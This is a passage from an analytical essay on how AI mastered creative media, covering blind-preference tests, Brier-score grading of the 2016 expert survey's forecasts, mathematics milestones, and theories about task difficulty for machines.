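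People who say they strongly dislike AI art sometimes prefer it in a blind test. Among the 1,278 people in Alexander's test who said they utterly loathed it, the two most popular pictures were machine-made. Stated intentions may be no more reliable than stated tastes. In Deezer's survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip a wholly generated song without listening, while 66 percent said they would play one at least once out of curiosity. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached number 1 in South Korea even though its makers had disclosed that the vocals were generated.

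### Sameness across many works

A blind test shows people one or two works at a time, so it can miss a fault that they would notice only after seeing many examples. The artist who explained the ruined gateway to Alexander compared the problem to food. Suppose everyone could make an adequate meal for a few cents, and your friends began inviting you to dinner far more often, but nearly always served the same oversweetened protein shake. You wouldn't mind the shake once, but you would tire of it after many dinners.

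For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Other people judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative and better written on average. But when Doshi and Hauser compared the texts by computer, these stories were more similar to one another than the unaided ones.

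Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment gives a less direct measure. Models from three companies were told to imitate 50 very different authors, working from instructions alone. A commercial detector still recognized 97 percent of their passages as machine-written, and it mislabeled none of the human passages. The machine passages evidently shared some traits whichever author the models were imitating, including a high density of clichés. When models were each fine-tuned on a single author's books, the detector caught only 3 percent of their passages.

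The drop in detection suggests that much of the familiar machine style comes from how companies train their general-purpose models, and that language models can write without it. But writing that is harder to detect isn't necessarily more varied, because each of the 30 fine-tuned models could be repetitive in a new way.

### The order at the two thresholds

| Medium | Correct answers in blind tests (guessing gives 50%) | Preferred in blind tests |
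|---|---|---|
| Prose and poetry | 46.6% for poems by ChatGPT-3.5 | Machine, for general readers; for trained writers, only after fine-tuning |
| Images | 60% for selected pictures in 2024; 54% for models released since 2025 | Machine, slightly, for selected pictures |
| Music | No comparable percentage | Machine, against freely licensed recordings |
| Video | 57% for five-second clips in January 2026 | Runway did not ask |
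| Code | METR did not ask | Human, for models up to September 2025 |

Short poems were the first of these works to become indistinguishable to a general audience. Porter and Machery published their test in 2024, but the model they used, ChatGPT-3.5, dates from November 2022, when people could still spot most Midjourney pictures. This reverses the order in which machines learned to produce finished work on request, where images came a few months before prose. Video comes after images in both orders. Pictures from recent models are close to indistinguishable, while even Runway's short clips had not quite reached that point. Music is hard to place. Deezer's result would make it indistinguishable by late 2025, but the listeners in *Echoes of Humanity* could still tell some machine songs from human ones when they had a similar song to compare.

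General audiences had preferred machine work in poetry and pictures by 2024 and in music by June 2025. These are the dates of the tests, so the models may have been good enough earlier. Code was among the first media to be usable, but it comes last of the four with any evidence of preference. Part of the reason is that METR's reviewers were experts who would have to maintain the code, while most of the people who preferred the machine's poems, pictures and songs were not experts and had nothing at stake. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment judged prose from models given only instructions about as harshly as METR's reviewers judged code.

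## How accurate were the forecasts when scored?

Most of the early statements about machines and art carried no dates, so nobody can say exactly how wrong they were. The 2016 survey is different, because its respondents attached dates and probabilities to particular tasks. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

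Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance gets a squared gap of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

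Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Squaring also penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones in March 2023, using only the answers from researchers who had given dates. Levermore compared the milestones they expected to be feasible within 5.5 years with those labs had publicly achieved after about 6.5. Levermore allowed the extra year because the survey counted a milestone as "feasible" even if a lab might still need up to a year to build the system.

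By this count, machines had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shorter by the same factor. Overall, the forecasts were neither clearly too slow nor clearly too fast.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, which raised the score to 0.31. A shuffle keeps the same dates but breaks their link to the tasks, so the rise suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But Levermore tried only one shuffle. With the same outcomes and rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in ten scores at least as well as the researchers did. Their ordering probably carried some information, though less than the score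 of 0.31 suggests. Someone who knew that machines would meet ten milestones, but not which ones, could have given every milestone a 31 percent chance and also scored 0.21.

The score can't be used to test how well researchers ordered the creative media, because the code, the essay, both songs, the video task and the novel all count as 10 percent forecasts. When 5.5 years fell between two of the dates that researchers had given, Levermore used the lower probability. Drawing a straight line between the dates instead would give the essay 38 percent and each song 14 percent. The overall score would then be 0.22, almost unchanged.

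Levermore acknowledges that some outcomes are matters of judgment. Labs may have had unpublished systems that met more milestones. Two days after publication, Levermore changed the verdicts on two milestones, playing StarCraft and explaining a machine's moves in a game, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

The verdict on the essay was the most disputed. Levermore marked the milestone unmet because no one seemed to have reported high marks for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT. In the comments on a copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader objected that teachers were already seeing suspiciously good work. Another reader had ChatGPT answer the survey's own question about whaling and gave the result to a history teacher, who awarded it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, released the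 same month as the post, met the milestone, but kept the verdict because the scoring cutoff was February. Counting the essay as met would have raised the score to about 0.24.

Levermore's table marks the milestone "Generate video from a photograph" as met, but the survey's task was to show a filmed place from a new angle. A program can animate a photograph convincingly without being able to do that.

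### The ten-year forecasts

The survey closed on 28 June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts came due by 28 June 2026. The table scores the median probabilities that AI Impacts published for the video task and four other creative tasks. Several outcomes are uncertain, so the table gives the squared error both if the task was achieved and if it was not.

| Task | Median chance within 10 years | Feasible by June 2026? | Squared error if yes | Squared error if no |
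|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High-school history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Song that passes for a named artist's | 60% | Untested | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Top 40 song | 27.5% | Probably | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| New York Times bestseller | 1% | Unclear | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 50% | Probably | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 55% | Probably not | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
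| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Probably not | 0.181 | 0.331 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Prove theorems for top journals | 5% | Probably | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The definition of "feasible" gives a lab a year to build the system, so results from later in 2026 count as evidence unless they depended on a discovery made after June.

The Python milestone is the easiest to settle. Codex solved a good share of small Python problems in 2021, and quicksort is a standard textbook exercise. The forecast still scores 0.25, because a 50 percent forecast gets that score whether or not the milestone is met. For the same reason, the doubt about Levermore's video verdict doesn't affect the ten-year score.

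The case for counting the essay task as achieved is that models had improved greatly since the teacher gave one's essay 5 out of 9. That model was more than three years old by the closing date. The requirement to "pass plagiarism detectors" is easy to meet if it refers to software that looks for copied passages, because language models seldom copy at length. It is harder to meet if it includes software that looks for machine-written text. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on individual authors, a commercial detector caught only 3 percent of the passages, and a well-funded lab could do the same with student essays. The 25 percent forecast was therefore fairly bad, with a squared error of 0.5625.

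Whether the Top 40 song milestone was met depends on how "good enough to reach" is read. No generated song was known to have entered the US Top 40 by the deadline, and "Rubberz" later reached only number 58. But the milestone concerns a song's quality rather than its sales, and two songs that charted in other countries are relevant to that. In May 2026 a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with generated vocals and drums reached number two in Australia, according to Rock 102's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). It shows that a large audience will accept a generated voice, but it is weak evidence about composing, because the tune was already a hit. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", with most of its music and singing generated by Suno, came out five days before the deadline and went on to top the Korean chart. On balance, the milestone was probably met.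 If an actual US hit is required, the other column applies, and the error falls from 0.526 to 0.076.

Nobody seems to have tested an imitation of a singer's songs on that singer's experienced fans. Listeners have trouble telling Suno's songs from human ones, but this doesn't settle whether an imitation would fool fans, who know the singer's voice and habits far better than a survey respondent knows pop music in general.

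The forecast about the novel is the hardest to judge and affects the score most. General readers have preferred machine-written passages in blind tests, but those passages were 450 words, much shorter than a book. If a leading lab could have produced a bestseller by June 2027, the 1 percent forecast has a squared error of 0.980, close to the maximum of 1. If not, the error is 0.0001. A forecast of 10 percent would have lowered the larger error to 0.81 and raised the smaller one to only 0.01.

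### Laundry and LEGO

Levermore marked both robot tasks unmet in early 2023. Robot makers have since filmed their machines folding shirts and towels, but these promotional films don't show that a robot can fold whatever clothes a customer leaves as quickly and as well as a shop employee. The LEGO task covers "any" set, including some with thousands of small pieces, and doesn't allow specialized hardware.

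Both "probably not" verdicts are uncertain. A company might have been closer than its public work suggested, and the definition of "feasible" gives it another year. But the verdicts hardly affect the scores, because the forecasts were only slightly above 50%. The laundry forecast scores 0.2025 if the task was feasible and 0.3025 if it wasn't.

### Mathematics

The two mathematical forecasts had the largest clear errors. In the Putnam competition, students attempt 12 problems worth 10 points each. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports a best human score of 110 out of 120 and a median of 2 for December 2025.

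The startup Axiom received the problems during the exam and had its program, AxiomProver, write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the program solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, which would have tied for 19th place in the ranking in MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). That run alone doesn't meet the milestone if the time limit counts, but the survey didn't mention a time limit. *LEAP* (2026) reports that its system also solved all 12 and lists a third system, Numina-Lean-Agent, with the same result.

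*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also reports that the competition's own graders marked six entries they knew language models had written. The best earned 86 percent, or about 103 points, enough for third place. It used a method from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), whose model had scored 118 on the previous year's problems, compared with 90 for that year's best student.

The researchers' aggregate forecast was 33.8 years. Machines took about nine and a half years, so the forecast was about 24 years too late. The 5 percent probability has a squared error of 0.9025.

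The other mathematical milestone required a machine to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to generate the theorems as well. By the closing date there was good evidence that machines could prove such theorems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians thought the disproof worthy of a top journal. That month *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted articles built on Axiom's proofs, although people had written the articles.

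It is less clear whether this was routine by June. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. Nature reported that the best system solved six and that all four systems failed on three of the others. But the year allowed for building a system makes later results relevant too. In October, as Liu recounts, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, which an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. Three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error and fourteen were revised, but most were neither withdrawn nor revised. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for many people the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude and released in Lean. The proof is strong evidence of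 Claude's mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that it can work autonomously, because Alpöge was involved in finding it.

The remaining doubt is about generating the theorems. Most of the best-known results answered questions that people had posed, and choosing a question worth answering is a different skill. A strict judge could therefore say the milestone has not been met. But the aggregate forecast was 43.4 years, and most of what the milestone describes was feasible after ten.

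### How good were the creative forecasts?

If both songs count as met and the novel doesn't, the average squared error for the five creative tasks is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent to everything. The average ranges from 0.21 to 0.54 depending on the three uncertain outcomes, and it falls below 0.25 only if the hit song and the novel both count as unmet. Under the most likely verdicts, the four tasks outside the arts average 0.61, so these researchers forecast the creative tasks more accurately than those four.

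The result looks different for the researchers who gave dates. They expected the essay in 7 years, or mid-2023, and GPT-4 came out in March of that year. They expected each kind of song in 10 years, or mid-2026, which is when "Rubberz" and "The Adult I Dreamed Of" appeared. Their forecast for Python was about five years too late, if Codex is the right comparison.

Their answers also imply ten-year probabilities of 50 percent for the code and for each song, about 65 percent for the essay (by drawing a straight line between their dates) and 10 percent for the novel. The average squared error is 0.18 if the novel is unmet and 0.34 if it is met. The verdicts on the songs don't affect these averages because a 50 percent forecast has the same squared error either way.

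Both groups of researchers came from the same conferences and answered an equivalent question about the same tasks. It is reasonable to call the group that gave probabilities too pessimistic about creative work, but that description fits the group that gave dates poorly, except perhaps on the novel. On laundry, the group that gave dates did worse. They put a 90 percent chance on a robot matching the shop employee within ten years, which gives a squared error of 0.81 if no lab could have built one.

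Each median also comes from few people, sometimes only a dozen, and these ten tasks are fewer than a third of those in the survey, so the averages are weak evidence of how skilled the forecasters were in general.

### Comparing the order

Forecasters can put tasks in the right order even if they get every date wrong. The aggregate forecasts of Grace and colleagues put the creative tasks in the order code, essay, songs, video and novel, and only video may be out of place. Machines wrote simple code by 2021, probably wrote a good essay by 2023, and produced songs fit for a national chart by 2026. The novel is still in doubt. If Levermore was right that the video task was feasible by early 2023, it came before the essay and well before the songs.

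Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, with 0 for no relation. With the two songs counted as one task, the correlation is 0.7 if video came second and 1 if it came where the researchers put it. A random ordering of five tasks would score 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time.

That is a good result, but it was partly lucky. Predicting that a bestselling novel would come after a page of code takes little foresight, and the researchers who gave probabilities expected the essay to come after both songs, when it probably came before them.

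The forecast order looks much worse once other kinds of work are included. Adding laundry, LEGO, the Putnam and publishable theorems to the code, the essay, the hit song and the novel makes eight tasks. The researchers expected machines to master laundry first and the two mathematical tasks last. Machines reached the Putnam standard soon after the essay standard, and may still not have reached the one for laundry. If laundry, LEGO and the novel are tied for last place, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual orders is about −0.1, so the forecasts did not predict the order of these eight tasks. The eight include some of the survey's worst misses, and a more representative sample of the 32 milestones would look better. Levermore saw part of this pattern in 2023, when text generation and coding were ahead of the forecasts and robotics and game playing were behind.

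### Is the failure a myth?

A skeptic could argue that forecasters never expected machines to master creative work last, and that people invented this mistake after image generators surprised them. People tend to misremember what they and others expected once they know the outcome, and "everyone thought art would come last" makes a better story than a table of median forecasts.

The skeptic is mostly right about the order of the creative media. The researchers' aggregate order was close to what happened, and many of their dates for the essay and the songs were good. They made no forecast about still pictures. The only kind of work they may have wrongly put last is advanced mathematics.

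However, the survey contains a mild version of the mistake. Respondents who gave probabilities thought laundry and LEGO about twice as likely within ten years as the essay or the hit song. The essay was feasible by the deadline and the hit song probably was, while neither robot task clearly was. Hindsight can't have changed those answers, which date from 2016, but it could affect the verdicts on which tasks were feasible. A judge who has spent three years reading fluent machine prose may pass the essay too easily, and one who hasn't seen a robot in a clothing shop may be too strict about laundry.

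The skeptic's argument is much weaker against the broader belief that creative work as a whole would be automated last. Frey and Osborne, Altman and Kai-Fu Lee all stated versions of that belief between 2013 and 2018, before the image generators of 2022. None of them gave a date that would allow a Brier score, but Lee's flat statement that AI could not create has still proved wrong.

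## Which beliefs about difficulty failed?

Kai-Fu Lee thought creative jobs were safe because AI could optimize but not create. Other forecasters had their own reasons, usually beliefs about what makes a task hard for a machine. It helps to test these beliefs separately, because a mistaken one will keep producing wrong dates, while a single wrong date may be bad luck.

### Talents that people admire

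A skill that is rare and admired in people is not necessarily hard for machines. It is natural to assume otherwise, as Hofstadter seems to have done about both chess and music, but AI researchers had known since at least the 1980s that the assumption was unreliable. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Autor (2015) quotes the passage in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* and notes that computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox.

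Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants, so people now do both without noticing any effort. Formal reasoning is recent by comparison, and people find it slow and tiring because their brains are poorly suited to it. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person can calculate only by concentrating intensely to calm the pool, but a machine can calculate without the depths.

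Much of what happened fits this account. Machines solved every problem in a Putnam competition in which most students scored almost no points, but robots may still be unable to fold laundry, which most adults can do. Admiration predicts difficulty for machines better within a single kind of work. Machines wrote advertising copy long before it was reasonable to ask whether they could write a bestselling novel, and they wrote fragments of code before large programs.

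Researchers had known about the paradox for thirty years, but it prevented only part of the mistake about art. Though Frey and Osborne counted perception and manipulation among their bottlenecks, the paradox gave no clear answer about where art belonged. In 1997 Moravec described a "landscape of human competence" that rising water slowly floods as computers improve (reprinted in Thompson, 2023, *AI: The Great Flood*). Arithmetic lies in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Moravec expected the water to cover even the peaks within another half century. He did not mention painting or storytelling. When the physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape for a book in 2017, he put art, book writing and cinematography on the high ground.

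Anyone who thought of art as intuitive could reasonably have cited Moravec for the view that machines would master it late. Drawing and storytelling are products of culture, like algebra, but they also depend on vision and an intuitive grasp of other people, which are much older. In an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec wrote that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuitive ability was unconscious and would require trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

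Hans Moravec was right that intuition would take a great deal of computing and knowledge. But he expected robots to develop it over several generations, in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. The developers of language models skipped those stages and took the knowledge from what people had already written.

Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, suggested a different source of error. The researchers in the 2016 survey thought AI research was about 80 years from automation, longer than any other occupation on the list. Alexander wondered whether this was because they knew their own job in detail but imagined that writing a bestseller took little more than pen, paper and being good with words. This is only a guess, and the other forecasts only partly support it. Researchers also know programming in detail, yet their aggregate forecast for simple Python code such as quicksort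 was slightly earlier than for the essay or the songs. However, quicksort is a very small part of a programmer's job, so they may not have been thinking about the difficult parts.

### Skills that nobody can put into rules

Economists had a more careful argument. Autor explains that a programmer must usually understand every step of a task before a computer can do it. Simple bookkeeping meets this condition, but people do many things without being able to say how. In a 2014 paper, Autor had named this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote, "We know more than we can tell." Autor's examples are breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph, and developing a hypothesis about something poorly understood.

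The argument applied equally to art and to driving. Autor listed creativity with sensorimotor skills and common sense as abilities that humans evolved, and contrasted them with logic and mathematics, which people developed as formal tools. With Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, he had divided the work that computers could not do into "abstract" tasks that need intuition, creativity or persuasion, such as a composer's, and "manual" tasks that need someone to recognize a situation and adapt to it, such as a janitor's. Clerks, whose pay fell between the two, were the workers at risk. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules.

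Autor's view differs from the order that Altman called conventional wisdom. Someone who followed Autor would have expected both illustration and housework to resist automation, and would have had no particular reason to expect illustration to be automated last.

Learning from examples avoided the obstacle by changing what the programmer has to write. To make a program that recognizes wrens, she collects labeled photographs and writes a procedure that compares the program's answers with the labels and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the errors. She has to know what counts as an error, but she doesn't have to describe a wren or know how anyone recognizes one. What the program learns is spread over millions of numbers, and she can't explain it any better than a birdwatcher can explain how he recognizes a wren. For prose, the label is the next word in the text, so nobody has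 to write the labels.

Autor knew about machine learning and called it "an interesting exception" to the usual way of programming. The exception soon covered most of his own examples. Within a couple of years, phone apps were naming birds from photographs. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The machine-made proofs of 2026 suggest that forming hypotheses is within reach too.

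Breaking an egg is the only one of the four examples that requires hands. It also leaves no record of how hard the cook's fingers pressed, whereas writing leaves text that a program can learn from. Tacit knowledge was therefore a weaker barrier than it had seemed in tasks where people had recorded its results.

Some researchers also, in effect, applied Polanyi's paradox to judging creative work rather than making it. Frey and Osborne accepted that data could often replace rules, but they still thought highly creative work was safe from automation unless someone found a way to spell out human creative values. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly expected AI to have more trouble evaluating new ideas than generating them.

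But judgments of quality can also serve as training examples. Developers asked people which of two answers they preferred and trained models on the choices, so no one had to define good writing. The results pleased general readers, but the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment usually rejected machine prose until the researchers fine-tuned the model on a particular author's books.

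### Intent and experience

Another common belief was that machines could not do creative work because they had nothing to express. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* lists several versions of it, including that the creativity really belongs to the programmer, that the machine is not conscious and has no values, and that art is communication between human beings. She points out that people who make these arguments all grant, for the sake of argument, that the machine's work might look just like a person's. The arguments are about whether the machine deserves to be called creative, so even if they are correct, they give no reason to expect its pictures to be bad.

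Boden's own account of creativity is more useful for forecasting. She distinguishes three kinds:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Shakespeare compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style, such as another sonnet or another Impressionist landscape.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her example from science is August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene was a ring when chemists took organic molecules to be strings.

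She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

Most commissioned work is exploration. A client who orders a magazine cover wants a new picture in a style that readers will recognize. Boden says the street artists in London's Leicester Square draw new portraits every day without changing portraiture. Even Mozart spent most of his time exploring, according to *Computer Models of Creativity*. Critics and historians pay more attention to the rare works that transform a style. A forecaster who thought of Picasso when asked about machine art was imagining a much harder task than most illustrators perform.

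Machines had been exploring styles for decades. Harold Cohen, an established abstract painter, began work in the late 1960s on AARON, a program whose drawings later hung in major galleries. Cohen called himself a first-class colorist and AARON a world-class one. But he had to work out how to program its style, and David Cope took 25 years to build the musical database behind EMI. At that rate, automating illustration would have taken many people their whole careers. A single image generator could later work in thousands of styles without anyone writing rules for them.

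Boden expected combining ideas to be the hardest kind of creativity for machines, although it is the easiest for people. A computer can pair ideas endlessly, but choosing a pair that makes sense takes a huge store of everyday knowledge. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, used a network of more than 30,000 linked units to make punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." In 2004 Boden told readers not to expect subtler jokes soon.

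Her diagnosis that the programs lacked everyday knowledge was better than her forecast. Training on an enormous quantity of text and pictures supplied much of that knowledge. One of the best-known images from the first DALL-E, in January 2021, was an armchair shaped like an avocado. A person had thought of combining the two, so the program only had to find a shape that worked as both. The program did less than Shakespeare did when he linked sleep with knitting, but its task was close to what clients often want from an illustrator.

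It is harder to say whether machines can transform a style. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program showed people 12 images at a time and bred new ones from those they chose. It often produced pictures that looked nothing like their predecessors, but this also meant it could not sustain a style. A transformation also has to win people over, which can take longer than an artist's lifetime. Van Gogh sold one painting while he was alive. The public first used image generators four years ago, so it is too soon to know whether people will come to see any of their output as transforming a style.

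Intent affects how people receive a work. Cope found that many people dismissed EMI's music because no human had composed it, and that some refused to listen. Even admirers tended to treat the pieces as computer output that could be produced without end. In 2005 he destroyed the database, partly so that EMI would have a finite body of work, as human composers do. These reactions are a good reason to doubt that audiences will value machine work as much as human work, but not to doubt that machines could produce it.

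### The one-second rule

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) told executives that AI could probably automate, either then or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second. His examples were spotting suspicious behavior in security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. Andrew Ng was well placed to judge because he led a team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu. The rule suited the software of the time, which took an input such as a photograph and quickly returned a simple response such as a label.

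The rule that short tasks are easy for machines implies nothing about longer tasks, though readers could easily conclude that those were safe from automation. An illustration can take a person all day and an essay a whole evening, yet machines were producing both on request by the end of 2022.

Dividing the work into small steps would make the longer version of the rule true but useless to a forecaster, because the rule would no longer exclude anything. A 1,000-word essay is roughly 1,300 tokens, and choosing each token is a quick prediction of the kind Ng described. The same reasoning applies to anything a person can write down, including a proof that took years to find.

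The rule is also unreliable for quick tasks, because it doesn't specify how accurate the machine must be. A person can judge in under a second whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. A program that judged this correctly in 99.9 percent of video frames would, at 30 frames a second, still make a mistake about every 33 seconds, which is too often to let it drive.

A year later, in a talk called *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, Ng applied the rule to "anything" a typical person can do with less than a second of thinking. This version dropped the word "mental", so it would include catching a glass as it slides off a table, the kind of skill Moravec considered hardest for machines. Ng and Moravec seem to give opposite advice about effortless tasks. By 2016, machines had learned to recognize objects from labeled photographs, which supported Ng's rule and weakened Moravec's point about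 perception, but Moravec's point about movement still held.

### Mistakes that someone can throw away

People who rank tasks on a single scale of difficulty assume, without noticing, that errors matter equally in every task. No forecaster seems to have argued for this assumption, which implies that a machine that is right 95 percent of the time is equally close to mastering all of them.

The arithmetic is very different for tasks in which a person can discard the failures. If each attempt has a chance p of being usable, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one usable result from n attempts is

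1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Only 4 or 5 percent of PJ Accetturo's attempts at clips for the Kalshi commercial were usable. At 5 percent, 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of one good clip, and 60 attempts give about a 95 percent chance. A driver must get every safety-critical decision right, so if the chance of getting each one right is p, the chance of completing a trip with n decisions is pⁿ. With 99.99 percent accuracy and 10,000 decisions, that is about 37 percent. A program that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore be useful to a filmmaker, even though driving requires a failure rate far below one in 10,000 decisions.

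Real attempts are not fully independent. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the test problems on its first attempt and 70.2 percent within 100 attempts. If it had a 28.8 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 100, but some were too hard for it even with that many attempts.

Mistakes matter less in pictures than in novels or programs. A request for a fox in the snow has many acceptable answers, and a person can reject a bad one at a glance. Rejecting a bad novel takes longer because somebody has to read it first, and a program may contain a fault that nobody finds for months.

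Low tolerance of error explains the slow progress in driving better than the slow progress in laundry. A badly folded shirt harms no one and the robot can try again, so other difficulties must be holding the robots back, probably the ones Moravec described. Driving also came a little earlier than the usual contrast with art suggests. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, eighteen months before DALL-E 2. The service ran only in a part of the Phoenix area that the company had mapped in detail, whereas DALL-E 2 could be useful to people anywhere even if it was wrong much of the time.

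### Imitation and the best work

Defenders of the belief that art would resist machines can reply that it was about the best work, and that machines have mastered only competent imitation. Hofstadter wrote about new kinds of beauty, and no generated work has clearly opened a new direction in any art. The blind tests don't settle the matter, because the human passages that lost to fine-tuned models were themselves imitations, and the recordings that lost to Suno's songs were not the best that musicians have made. Doshi and Hauser also found that stories with AI ideas resembled one another, which one would expect from programs that learn the patterns in existing work.

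This reply is a strong defense of what Hofstadter wrote in 1979, though he had lost much of his confidence by the time he heard EMI's mazurka. It is a weaker defense of the other forecasters. Frey and Osborne's estimates covered working illustrators and composers, most of whom earn their living from competent work in familiar styles. The 2016 survey included questions about a school essay and a Top 40 song. Lee made no exception for ordinary creative work when he said that AI could not create.

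*Computer Models of Creativity* recounts that Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, warned against what he called "the superhuman human fallacy". People commit it when they declare that AI has failed because it can't match the greatest human minds, which most people can't match either. If only work as good as Shakespeare's counts as creative, machines may not have mastered creative work, but hardly any professional writers have.

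Mathematics offers some evidence that learning from existing work does not limit a machine to repeating it. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May 2026 could not have copied the disproof, because nobody had found one. The comparison with art is limited, because a new style of painting matters only if other people come to care about it, whereas a proof is valid even if nobody likes it.

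### Why people still choose creative skills

Many people continued to see creativity as protection against automation after image generators and ChatGPT appeared. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* (2026) describes experiments by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki. Most of the experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models' creative abilities widely known, but the last two date from 2023.

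In a pilot study of 194 people, most thought automation was more likely to replace basic technical skills than creative ones. In a follow-up study, 295 people imagined that they had just graduated from college. Half read about competition from AI and automation, and the other half about competition from immigrants and foreign workers. Each person then chose three skills out of twelve to emphasize in a cover letter. Those who had read about automation gave creative skills higher priority than the other half did, which suggests that they were responding to machines in particular rather than to any threat to their jobs.

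In other experiments, science and engineering students who read about competing with AI also leaned toward further training in creative rather than technical skills. So did graphic designers, whose work image generators would soon be able to imitate. People who read about automation were more likely to prefer an employer whose recruiting material described a creative culture rather than an analytical one.

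In the two experiments in 2023, participants still preferred to highlight creative skills in job applications and on LinkedIn after the researchers gave them more information about generative AI's ability to produce creative content. This does not necessarily mean they held a mistaken belief, because an applicant can know that a machine writes good advertisements and still think that employers want imaginative people. Gamez-Djokic describes the choice as "strategic positioning in the job market" and says the researchers do not claim that creativity is automation-proof. The participants also made their choices before generated songs and videos were widely available, so they might choose differently now.

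## What explains the order in which the media were mastered?

Moravec, Autor and Boden explained why some kinds of work are hard for machines, but their arguments would not have led a forecaster to expect pictures before songs, or songs before video. Engineers usually point to more mundane causes, such as how many numbers a program has to produce and whether there is enough material to learn from. Most of these causes probably had some effect, but it is harder to say how much, because almost any explanation can be made to fit the order of only five media.

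### The size of the output

A computer has to produce every value in a file, and the media differ enormously in how many they need.

| Work | How to count it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Page of prose | about 500 words | under 1,000 tokens |
| Color image | 512 × 512 pixels × 3 colors | 786,432 |
| Three minutes of stereo sound | 180 seconds × 44,100 × 2 channels | 15.9 million |
| Ten seconds of high-definition video | 240 frames × 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 colors | 1.5 billion |

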